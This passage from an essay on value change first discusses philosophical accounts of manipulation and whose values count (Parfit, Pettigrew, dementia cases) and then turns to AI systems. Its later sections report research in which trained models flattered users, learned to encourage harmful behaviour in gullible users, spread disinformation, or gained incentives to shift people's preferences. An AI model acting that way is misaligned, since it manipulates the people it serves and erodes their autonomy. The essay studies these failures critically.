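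Someone who debated this with Dai doubted that his own values would behave randomly. He expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations, and he thought anyone who persuaded him to prefer one would probably do so by changing his beliefs. He also asked how even a random ordering could be wrong, since it would not be wrong by the values that produced it. Dai replied that philosophical reasoning might show how to extend the less arbitrary parts of people's values to alien situations. He had no definitive account of what makes a value arbitrary, but he considered values less arbitrary if people learned them about familiar situations as children, or if they had a deep philosophical justification. A value caused by a cosmic ray hitting someone's brain would be much more arbitrary.

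Dai disagrees here with Brandt, whose treatment was meant to weaken the effects of childhood. The woman whose parents taught her to prize honesty could count her upbringing in the value's favour under Dai's standard, but under Brandt's she would have to check whether she is just repeating an old association.

Dai also points out that the danger is greater for people who think they still have something to learn about their values. People who are sure of their values can tell an AI to block any message that might change them, but those who are unsure can't do this without giving up on learning. An AI that tries to help them might corrupt their values by asking about unfamiliar choices, but if it never asks, it may be unable to act.

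### Conditions that might protect reflection

One safeguard is to discount any source that could have convinced the person of anything. If an orator can win an audience over to either side of every question, his success is no evidence of whether the side he took is right. Carlsmith thinks this safeguard helps but finds exceptions in both directions. People come to love whichever town they grew up in, and few would call that brainwashing. And some harmful ideas might persuade people only because of their content, so an orator could not use them to argue for the opposite.

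The person could also hear the arguments in several orders and trust a result only if it stays the same in all of them. This would protect the man reconsidering his religion from anyone who controlled the order of his reading. His two results differ, so he would conclude that these arguments had not settled the matter.

Requiring the person to approve of every step is not enough to prevent corruption. The idealistic lawyer approved of all 100 of her compromises, because each one changed the values by which she judged the next. She would have been safer if her original self had reviewed the whole path in advance. But a racist's original self might veto the whole path to respecting his neighbours, so giving the original self more power protects bad values as well as good ones.

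We could also have other people check the steps, or imagine copies of the person doing so. Carlsmith finds no natural place to stop adding checks. If ten copies of him checked each step for a thousand years, he could still ask why not a hundred copies, and who would check them. A real person can stop when further checks no longer change the answer, but must accept some risk that the next one would have.

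Choosing these conditions does involve values, though not always the ones in dispute. People who disagree about almost everything still want accurate facts, a night's sleep and both sides of the argument when they choose a surgeon. Requiring the same for reflection on jazz doesn't favour Elsa's cult or its critics. Other conditions are less neutral. Vividly imagining the suffering of strangers will probably strengthen generous values, and demanding strict consistency may weaken loyalties that fit no general principle. If the cult designed the reflection, it might choose conditions that favour its own values, such as a week of fasting beforehand.

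Someone might choose the conditions for ideal reflection because they produce the answer he wants. Elsa could reduce this risk by fixing the conditions before she knows the result, and by choosing them with standards that the cult did not change. She might ask how she would want to decide whether to have an operation, or how she made important decisions before she joined. Sally has no unchanged standards left for deciding whether to kill.

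## Deciding whose judgment counts when the tests disagree

Suppose Elsa has learned exactly what the cult did to her and says she is glad of it, so she passes the disclosure test. But the drugs bypassed her reasoning, and she would keep her love of jazz under about half of the reasonable ways of reflecting on it. The person who decides what to make of these results could be Elsa as she was before the cult, Elsa as she is now, or someone else. No standpoint is neutral between her old values and her new ones, so each judge would bring their own values to the decision.

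### The earlier self

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he asks her to promise that she never will. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as only his "corrupted later self". In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

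If a smoker had made the nobleman's wife promise never to give him cigarettes, she could refuse him however much he begged, because, Parfit explains, addiction clouds judgment. But nothing clouds the nobleman's judgment, and most of us think that a person of sound mind can always release someone from a promise made to him. Parfit compares the nobleman to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order. If the general then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. So the wife can refuse her husband only if she thinks he is, in some sense, no longer the man she made the promise to.

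Parfit's theory of personal identity allows for that thought. He holds that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness, such as shared memories, intentions and traits of character. Connectedness comes in degrees and weakens over the years. When it has weakened greatly, we can speak of an earlier and a later self, and the wife may feel that the only man who could release her no longer exists.

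Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that the theory also works against the young man. On Parfit's view people can bind only themselves, so if the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to give away the older man's land. The wife has also changed over the twenty years or so. If she is a new self too, she is no longer bound by the promise. If both have changed only in part, she keeps some of her obligation and he keeps some of his power to release her, and Beck thinks we can't tell whether the two cancel out. He adds that a woman whose husband has ceased to exist is a widow, so she may no longer be the wife whose consent the document requires.

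Parfit compares future selves to future generations, who have no vote and cannot defend themselves. His example is a boy who takes up smoking, but the comparison also applies to the middle-aged nobleman, who had no say in his younger self's decision.

The example doesn't explain why the nobleman's ideals faded. He may have spent twenty years watching what became of estates that other landowners gave away. In that case, calling him corrupted would only express what his younger self would have thought of him. Or his rich friends may have kept him drunk and flattered until he stopped caring about the peasants. His wife would then have a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on dividing him into two selves. An earlier self's objection counts for much more when we also have evidence that something interfered with the person's reasoning.

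Scott Alexander's essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) is about changes that come in small steps. Gandhi refuses a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. He then accepts a million to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill, because that seems safe and he could give the money to charity. Suppose the original Gandhi would stop at five pills. After taking them, he has only 95% of his original reluctance, and going down to 90% seems acceptable to him. If each version of him is comfortable losing another five points, he will have taken all 100 pills after twenty rounds.

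The idealistic lawyer lost her concern for justice in much the same way. Alexander adds that Gandhi can stop the slide by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend before he starts, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. The later Gandhi will want to move the limit to 90%, but he would lose his possessions if he did. This is a better use of an earlier self's authority than the nobleman's document, because Gandhi knows that a pill, not an argument, will change his mind. The nobleman bound himself against every reason for changing his mind, including good ones.

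But suppose someone offers Chuck, the killer who made himself cruel, the pills in reverse. Each one makes him 1% kinder, and he asks a friend to make sure he stops at five. His reasoning is the same as Gandhi's, yet few people would want to help him. We seem to respect Gandhi's limit partly because we agree with his values.

### The later self

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes what someone values. Having a child is a standard example. She argues that people often can't tell beforehand how good such a change would be for them, because they don't know what it is like to live with the new values. She suggests they ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become.

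The later self knows what the new life is like, which seems a good reason to ask them, but Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein found a problem with relying on their answer. Pettigrew takes up this problem in an article on nudges. A nudge steers people towards an option without forbidding the others, and one test of its legitimacy is whether the people it steers think it legitimate. Suppose a government campaign nudges a couple into having a baby. Beforehand they would have called this meddling, but now they adore their daughter and are grateful for the campaign. Their approval is sincere, but they approve only because the nudge changed their values.

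Elsa's gratitude to the cult has the same defect. She knows better than her earlier self how much pleasure a person can get from jazz, but she is a poor judge of whether the change was worth making, because she now measures everything she gave up by her new values.

Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that no single self should decide. He wrote the book after a long period of wondering whether to adopt a child. As Pettigrew explains, his current values might favour remaining childless, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. He proposes that a person facing such a choice should act like a group whose members disagree. They use their present beliefs about what will happen, but take a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value:

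EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) × [w₁U₁(O) + w₂U₂(O) + …]

Here P comes from the person's current beliefs, each U is the utility function of one self, and the weights w add up to 1. Suppose the nobleman's young self rates giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 0, while his middle-aged self rates giving it away at 0 and keeping it at 8. If each self has half the weight, giving it away wins by 5 to 4. If the middle-aged self has 60% of the weight, keeping it wins by 4.8 to 4. The answer depends on the weights and on whether the young self's 10 and the middle-aged self's 8 are on the same scale.

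Installed values cause a further problem, because whoever installs a value also creates a self whose judgment counts. Suppose we weight each self's judgment by how long that self lasts. If the cult changes Elsa at 25 and she lives to 85, the self it produced lasts 60 of her 85 years and gets about 71% of the weight. Manipulators would then gain by starting early. We could give less weight to a self produced by bypassing, but we would first have to establish how the change happened.

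### When someone can no longer understand the old value

Families of people with dementia face this choice. Andrew Franklin-Hall gives two examples in *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2024). Mr Amato has Alzheimer's disease and lives fairly contentedly in a care home. He walks around half undressed and has little privacy. None of this bothers him, but he used to think propriety and privacy were essential to a dignified life. Ms Bell, who also has dementia, is giving the family heirlooms to neighbours and friends, and she takes joy in it. Keeping them in the family once meant a great deal to her. When her daughter reminds her of this, she usually makes a joke and changes the subject.

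Nobody manipulated either person, but an illness may have changed what they care about without giving them a reason to change. Philosophers disagree about whether their old values still affect what is good for them.

| | Whose values count | Mr Amato's old concern for privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Rebecca Dresser | The present self's | Doesn't count if he can no longer care about it |
| Ronald Dworkin | The present self's, until the person loses any sense of their life as a whole | Counts if he has lost that sense |
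| Agnieszka Jaworska | The present self's, as long as the person can still value or care about things | Probably doesn't count, since he seems to care about his friends |
| Andrew Franklin-Hall | The present self's, except on matters where the person can no longer reflect on the old value | Counts if he can't understand why privacy mattered to him |

Dworkin distinguishes our interest in pleasant experiences from our "critical" interests, such as achieving something or living up to an ideal. He thinks nothing can serve someone's critical interests unless they endorse it, which normally favours the present self. But a person with advanced dementia may have no view of what makes their life good, so Dworkin relies on the last view they had. Dresser finds it "nonsense" to claim that dignity or privacy affects the well-being of many severely impaired patients. Jaworska requires less than Dworkin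 does before the present self's judgment counts. In her earlier work, she holds that people still have values if they can say what is good about something and accept that they might be wrong. Many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease can do both.

Franklin-Hall considers one value at a time. If Ms Bell understands why she used to keep the heirlooms and now prefers to see her friends enjoy them, she has revised her value, and her daughter should go by the new one. If she can't grasp what they meant to her, she hasn't revised the value, and her old view remains her last real judgment. Her joke fits either case. Her daughter might learn more by asking Ms Bell what her own mother would have thought of the gifts. Even if the old value counts, Ms Bell's pleasure in giving also counts and may outweigh it.

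This is a sensible way to decide between selves when a person has lost both a value and the ability to understand it. It works badly for Sweet Sally, the kind woman to whom psychologists gave a killer's values. Her memory is intact, and she can presumably explain why killing used to be unthinkable to her, but the explanation no longer moves her. If being able to reflect on the old value were enough, we would have to accept her new verdict. We also need to ask whether reflection contributed to the change, and in Sally's case it didn't.

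### Outsiders and the "true self"

When people judge which of someone else's values are truly that person's own, they tend to choose the ones they approve of themselves. So they aren't necessarily better judges than the person who was influenced, even though the influence didn't affect them.

In 2014 the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom and the philosopher Joshua Knobe reported experiments in which people read about someone who had changed. In the first, 130 participants said whether each change came from the person's "true self", the deepest part of his being, or from his "surface self", "the things that he learned from society or others". A value from the surface self is close to what we have been calling an installed value. Participants knew almost nothing about how the changes had come about, but they were more likely to attribute a change to the true self when it was for the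 better than when it was for the worse.

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the experiments with 803 Americans. Each participant read about four changes for the better and four for the worse. On average, they attributed 2.72 of the four good changes and 2.14 of the four bad ones to the true self. When the change involved alcoholism, 65% attributed it to the true self if it was for the better and 35% if it was for the worse. Stories about a boss and a romantic partner fit this pattern only when participants used a nine-point scale.

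The other experiment, which originally had 201 participants, used changes that liberals and conservatives judge differently. One person stopped being sexist and came to believe in equality, for example, and another went from atheism to religion. Participants rated how far each change was the emergence of something that had always been deep within the person. Lee and Feldman found these averages:

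| | Changes towards liberal values | Changes towards conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal participants (414) | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservative participants (218) | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Participants' politics mattered far more here than in the original experiment, and whether a change was good or bad mattered less. Participants also attributed slightly more than half of the bad changes to the true self, so they were not simply reporting their own values. But liberals and conservatives who read the same story differed by more than a point, which is a serious problem if we want one of them to decide which of Elsa's values are her own.

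In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues found the same tendency even among Americans with a low opinion of humanity and, to a similar degree, in Russia, Singapore and Colombia. They chose those countries as examples of "interdependent" cultures, a category that many anthropologists consider too vague to be useful, according to *'True self' Journal Club*. That criticism affects how far we can generalise from the four countries more than it affects the results themselves. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe have also tried to explain why people's moral opinions influence a range of judgments about another person's mental states, even when the facts about that person's psychology stay the same.

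In *The True Self*, Strohminger, Knobe and Newman review this research and conclude that the true self is a fiction, though perhaps a useful one. What people count as part of the true self depends on what they value, and they tend to see it as good even when everything a person does suggests the opposite. When the paper was written, the only method that had removed this tendency was telling participants outright that someone's true self was bad.

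The same bias could affect decisions about dementia. Strohminger and colleagues describe research in which patients with frontotemporal dementia, which mainly damages moral capacities, seemed to their families to have changed more "deep down" than patients with Alzheimer's disease did. A son may therefore feel that his father is no longer himself if the illness makes him rude, but has finally become himself if it makes him gentle. The son can't tell from either feeling whether his father had any say in the change.

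People judge themselves in much the same way. Lee and Feldman's participants rated the goodness of their own true selves at 83 out of 100 and the average person's at 72. If we ask Elsa which of her values are "really her", she will probably name the ones she now endorses, so her answer won't tell us which ones the cult installed.

Outsiders are more useful as witnesses than as judges. Elsa's sister can tell us that Elsa slept three hours a night during her first month with the cult, and her own opinion of jazz doesn't affect that testimony. If outsiders have to judge, we can include people who disagree about the value. We can also ask each judge whether they would object to the cult's methods if the cult had used them to teach something the judge believes in.

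### Combining the evidence

Once we have the facts, we can at least combine them consistently. To illustrate with invented figures, imagine 1,000 people who, like Finley, came to love jazz while using a recommender system. Suppose the process bypassed the reasoning of 30% of them. Of those people, 80% then discover records showing that the platform covertly targeted them, as do 20% of the others. Finally, we ask whether they endorse their love of jazz.

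| | Reasoning bypassed | Reasoning not bypassed | Chance of bypassing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Those with a record of covert targeting | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| Those who also endorse the value, if 60% of bypassed people and 90% of the others do | 144 | 126 | 53% |
| Those who also endorse the value, if 90% of both groups do | 216 | 126 | 63% |

In the third row, the odds of bypassing are 3/7 × 4 × 0.6/0.9 = 8/7, a probability of about 53%. In the last row, the platform is so good at producing endorsement that a yes doesn't change the probability of bypassing. With the 60% and 90% endorsement rates, 96 bypassed people and 14 others would reject the value, so someone who rejected it would have an 87% chance of having been bypassed.

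This multiplication works only if we choose the rates carefully. The 60% has to be the rate among bypassed people whom the platform targeted. They may endorse the value more often than other bypassed people if the platform targets those it can win over most completely. Their answers also depend on how we ask, since people will sometimes defend choices they never made. The result depends on the starting figure too, and if the process bypassed only 10% of users, the record would raise the chance to just 31%. Nobody has measured any of these rates for terminal values, so the calculation is mainly useful for working out which facts would change our minds.

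Even a certain answer about how Finley came to love jazz would leave open whether to undo the change.

### Restoring the old value, informing the person, or leaving things alone

Suppose we could reverse Finley's change, and that reversing a value Finley reasoned their way to would do 9 units of harm, while leaving an installed one in place would do 3. Let p be the chance that the process bypassed Finley's reasoning. Reversing the change does less harm on average only if 3p is greater than 9(1 − p), so p must be above 75%. Neither 53% nor 63% is enough. If leaving a love of jazz in place does no harm, we should not reverse it at any probability short of certainty. A small probability might be enough to justify reversing a taste for murder. The harms often matter more than the probability, and to estimate them we need a standard for what makes a value worse.

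Telling Finley what we know is usually the safest first step, because Finley then decides what to do. But it may achieve little, since people who learned that an AI writing assistant was biased kept the opinions it had moved them towards. Telling someone can also install a value, as it would if Elsa's parents told her about the drugs every Sunday and never mentioned the concerts she enjoyed. They could reduce this risk by giving her the records, letting her question former members who disagree with one another, and then leaving her alone for a while.

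Restoring an old value without consent is much harder to justify. The person's later gratitude wouldn't be enough to justify it. If we secretly hypnotised the woman with the step count back into valuing her friends, her gratitude would have the same defect as the couple's after the campaign. The deprogrammers who kidnapped members of the Unification Church were also sure they were restoring people's real values.

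Consent given beforehand is better evidence, provided the person knew what they were guarding against. Gandhi's instructions to his friend meet this condition. Similarly, a patient starting a dopamine drug could ask her doctor to lower the dose if she begins to gamble, even if she then says she has never been happier. The doctor would have good reason to take that request seriously, though he would still need to consider what she wants at that point and how much a lower dose would worsen her tremor.

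If a change is reversible, we may not have to choose between the two selves. Mr. B., the Johnny Cash fan, could discuss his treatment once with his stimulators on and once with them off. If he gave the same answer both times, neither version of him would have overruled the other. If the answers differed, he could at least try one setting for a month and then reconsider.

But preferring the reversible option can favour one side. The nobleman can keep his land this year and give it away next year, but once the peasants have it, he can't easily get it back. If his wife revokes the document out of caution, so that he can decide later, she in effect hands the decision to the middle-aged man, who has no intention of giving the land away. She could instead delay her answer until he has explained what he used to see in the plan and what changed his mind. If he explains this well, she has less reason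 to think he has been corrupted. She must still consider her promise and the peasants who have been expecting the land.

We can act against an influence without trying to change the value it instilled. A court could close Elsa's cult and award her damages while she goes on listening to jazz. A regulator could stop a platform from covertly targeting people without trying to change the tastes of people the platform has already reached.

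Sally is the best candidate for restoration, even though we can keep her away from George without deciding which Sally's judgment counts. We know exactly what the psychologists did, when they did it and what she valued the evening before, and she would surely have begged us to reverse it. Reversing the operation the next morning would bypass her reasoning a second time, but it would also give her back the values she had worked for years to develop. The case for restoring her is weaker if we find her only after thirty years, when she has served a prison sentence, made new friends and perhaps talked herself out of killing anyone. By then she has her own reasons for much of what she values, and we would have to erase them to bring back the woman she was.

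## Designing AI systems that learn values without shifting them

Elsa's family can gather evidence before deciding which Elsa to listen to. The designers of an AI assistant have to decide which version of a user it should listen to before anyone uses it, because a system that learns what people want may also change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for junk food. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it could keep urging her to eat well, which she might resent, or soothe her worries until she enjoys fast food without guilt. Training will favour soothing her if that brings more satisfaction. Alice would then be truly satisfied, but with an outcome that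 would have horrified her when she gave the instructions.

People's satisfaction depends on what they want and what they get, so a system can raise it by changing either one. A reward for satisfaction alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

### A reward function that can change

Engineers often describe such a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues' model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the person's state, meaning everything about them that affects how they would score an action. The system's actions can change this state as well as the world.

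In symbols, s is the state of the world, θ is the state of the person, and a is the system's action. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the action leads to the new states s′ and θ′. R(s, a, s′; θ) is the score that a person in state θ would give to that step. An ordinary process has one score per step, but here the same step can have a different score for every state the person might be in. The designers have to choose which scores to add up. The simplest totals are:

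Initial preferences: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀)

Current preferences: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

Final preferences: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ_H)

Here θ₀ is the person at the start, θₜ is the person at step t, and θ_H is the person after the last of H steps.

A change in θ is not necessarily a change in a terminal value. Carroll and colleagues let θ include beliefs, moods and hunger, because current methods of learning rewards can't reliably separate these from preferences. Marklund and colleagues showed that these methods can also mistake means for ends.

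### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step a system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a believer by the next step, or leave him alone, which returns him to his old self. The old Bob scores the content at −100 and being left alone at 10. The believer scores the content at 100 and being left alone at −100. If Bob starts as his old self and the system runs for three steps, the totals are:

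| Whose preferences count | Leave him alone each time | Show him the content each time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial ones | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob's current ones at each step | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob's final ones | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

If the system is scored by Bob's current preferences at each step, showing him the content for the first time earns it 110 points less than leaving him alone, because he scores the content at −100 and would have scored being left alone at 10. Each later showing earns 90 points more than leaving him alone. After two steps the system has 0 points, compared with 20 if it had never shown him the content, but from the third step on, influencing him gives the higher total.

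Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for changes that can't be undone. A system that maximises current preferences over a long enough period will make such a change if it raises someone's long-run average score above the best the system could achieve without it. The system will do this however much the change lowers the score at first.

If Bob's final preferences determine the score, influencing him scores higher than leaving him alone, even when there is only one step. After his conversion, Bob gives it 100 points, whereas the old Bob would have given 10 for being left alone.

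Using Bob's initial preferences protects him here, but only because he started out disliking the content. If he had already been a believer when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later stopped believing, it would convert him again, against his new wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking him again every year wouldn't necessarily help, because a believer will say he wants to stay one.

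A system that serves someone's initial preferences can even change that person in a way that makes them miserable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition talks him into poetry and keeps him at it, even though he scores every step at −10.

The old Bob couldn't settle the matter by scoring conversion far below −100 to reflect how bad he thinks it is. Even if he scored it low enough to outweigh everything the believer would later enjoy, the believer could raise his own scores in reply, and the two could go on like this forever. Adding their scores also assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, which was a problem for Pettigrew's weighted average too.

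### Eight objectives and their flaws

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose scores count. The table's last column shows how each would affect Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories and the system runs for at least three steps.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Main flaw | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Rewards making people easier to please | Converts him |
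| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores everything earlier selves wanted | Converts him |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences or make later selves miserable | Leaves him alone |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Can't help people improve on that path, and can still influence them badly | Leaves him alone |
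| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but their preferences must develop as they would have without the system | Rules out good influence, and often everything but inaction | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking only one step ahead | Allows influence that pays at once, and makes the system less capable | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person's | Someone has to choose the version | Depends on the choice |
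| ParetoUD | Those of every version the person could become | May permit only inaction | Leaves him alone |

Recommender systems that maximise clicks over many sessions come close to real-time reward, because users click on what they want at the time. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished replies resembles final reward, because a reply can flatter or mislead people before they rate it. Extrapolated volition is a privileged reward in which the chosen version of the person is an idealised one.

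Neither a short planning horizon nor a long one is safe in every case. A system that looks only one step ahead can't plan Bob's conversion, but it can still influence users in other ways. For example, it can be rewarded for showing a sensational headline because the user clicks immediately and only later loses trust in the site. A system that looks further ahead would count that loss and show ordinary news instead. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

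ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. Its first requirement, which Carroll and colleagues call "unambiguous desirability", is that every version of the person the system could bring about must rate the system's behaviour at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system must then choose one that can't be made better for one version without being worse for another.

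In Bob's case, the rule permits only inaction. If the system shows him conspiracy content once in three steps, the old Bob's total falls from 30 to −80, so he vetoes it. The believer would welcome the content, but his approval can't override the veto. A system that could change Bob in many more ways would have to satisfy many more possible Bobs, and one of them might veto almost any action. This makes the rule hard to use with the systems that have the most influence.

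Even unanimity doesn't guarantee that influence is good. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. ParetoUD permits the system to make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He then drinks the two he originally wanted, but worries more. Carroll and colleagues find it hard to say whether this is acceptable.

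They also doubt that any formula could choose correctly in every case, because two cases with identical scores can require different decisions. For example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. A digital trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise, which would energise her. When tired, she scores the nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Her scores are the same as Bob's, yet many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. A rule that uses only these scores must treat them alike. We could give the system more information about exercise and conspiracy theories, but somebody would still have to decide which information matters.

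### Comparing influence with doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a policy of doing nothing, π₀. Without the system, a person's preferences would still develop in some way, or in one of several ways with different probabilities. A policy π influences the person if it changes those probabilities:

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀)

An objective creates an incentive to influence a person's values if every policy that is best by that objective influences them. The influence is the difference between, for example, how much Finley values jazz after the videos and how much Finley would have valued it without them.

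The definition assumes that some action counts as doing nothing. This action is easy to identify for the digital trainer. But a news feed has to show something, and a blank page, a chronological feed and a list of the most popular stories could lead to different preferences. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

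We also have to know how people would have developed without the system. Withholding the system from some people isn't enough if everyone around them still uses it, a problem the experiments with social media feeds also had.

Even a perfect baseline wouldn't tell us which influences are bad. Suppose Bob's uncle sends him conspiracy videos every day and would convert him by spring if the system did nothing. A system that gave Bob good counterarguments would be influencing him by this definition. The definition also counts accidental effects. Other researchers have defined incentives more narrowly, counting an effect only if the system can gain by it. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because accidental influence can be harmful too.

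### What models have learned from people's approval

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The few users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it.

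OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help if flattery annoys people after a few weeks. But if a model can change what satisfies people for years, rewarding long-term satisfaction could strengthen the incentive to do so, just as a longer run makes converting Bob worthwhile.

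Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong habit. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of training. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and agreeing earns a reward of 0.2 while correcting the user earns 0. If β = 1, agreement rises only to about 23%. If β = 5, it rises to

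0.2e / (0.2e + 0.8) ≈ 40%

Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing agreement just enough to keep it from rising above its level before training. This could work for false claims if developers can identify them. It is harder to apply to terminal values, because people disagree about which ones a chatbot should challenge.

People's preference for agreement may be slight. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between two replies. They chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. The preference also depended on who was choosing. When a user had made an invalid moral claim, visitors to the website Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while participants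 in a project designed to collect diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

The largest effect that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured came after training, when they put a profile of the user directly before the question. Across 14 models, this raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. So even if developers remove all flattery from the training data, giving the model a memory of its users could bring some of it back.

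A model can also learn to treat some users differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with a small model and simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Some of the users were gullible and rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when only 2% were gullible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage such behaviour, while giving the others sensible advice. Adding safety training did little to stop this. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

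In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the reactions of simulated users without telling it what each user wanted. Some of the users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and readers decide. For every 10 percentage points added to the share of these users in training, the model cleared posters who were at fault 3 to 4 percentage points more often. When training included none of these users, the model cleared at-fault posters about as often as it had before training.

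The model had lowered its standard for everyone, including people who asked it to tell them directly if they were wrong, although it had not become worse at telling who was at fault. Across the runs with validation-seekers, the rate at which it cleared posters who were at fault rose by 11 percentage points for those who asked for honesty and by 13 for those who made no request. When the researchers instead told the model each user's goal during training, it mostly learned to treat users differently according to that goal. It cleared people who said they wanted validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter than before with others. Hiding people's traits from a model may therefore keep it from singling out the vulnerable few but spread a milder form of the same treatment to everyone.

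Training models to compete for an audience can make them spread disinformation, which is worse than flattery. In simulations reported in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), training models to win engagement on social media raised engagement by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. Training them to win votes raised vote share by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. Disinformation rose even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

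These experiments measure how models behave, but not how they affect people's values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) came closer by analysing 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that they could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In some, users repeatedly asked whether they or their partners were in the wrong, and accepted the chatbot's verdicts without question. The most serious kinds of risk appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. However, in a separate sample of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion.

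Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a model used to score replies during training favoured such behaviour. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the replies it scored highest did not noticeably increase or reduce the behaviour. So the scoring model had not simply learned users' approval of risky conversations, but it did not protect against them either.

In the 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues found no case in which someone's value judgments had actually become distorted, but they could detect one only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. Among conversations that users rated, those the researchers' classifier had flagged for actual distortion of value judgments received low ratings and often included signs of regret. We therefore have good evidence that training on approval can produce flattery and targeting, but much less evidence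 that either changes terminal values. The persuasion experiments don't supply that evidence, since they mostly measured attitudes to policies, and most of the effects faded.

A flattering chatbot may also be more likely to preserve people's values than to replace them. If it tells a man he was right to cut off his brother, it probably strengthens a judgment he had already made, and he may never have the doubts that a friend's disapproval would have raised.

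### Asking people how they want to change

A system might treat Bob and Diana differently if it knew which changes they would welcome. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish two things it could learn, meta-preferences, which are much like Frankfurt's second-order desires, and preference-change preferences, which are about how preferences should form. Diana might welcome nudges to exercise but not shame about her weight. Bob might be willing to change his mind about politics after a debate, but not after a month of videos that a system chose to keep him watching.

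Franklin and colleagues suggest that people have good reason to prefer influences that engage their capacity for reflection, serve their interests and help them towards goals they already have. They accept learning and deliberate character planning but not manipulation or induced addiction. Their article proposes a research programme, not a working system. Carroll and colleagues admit that their model has no explicit way to express preferences about kinds of influence. They suggest letting people score changes in their preferences as well as the system's actions.

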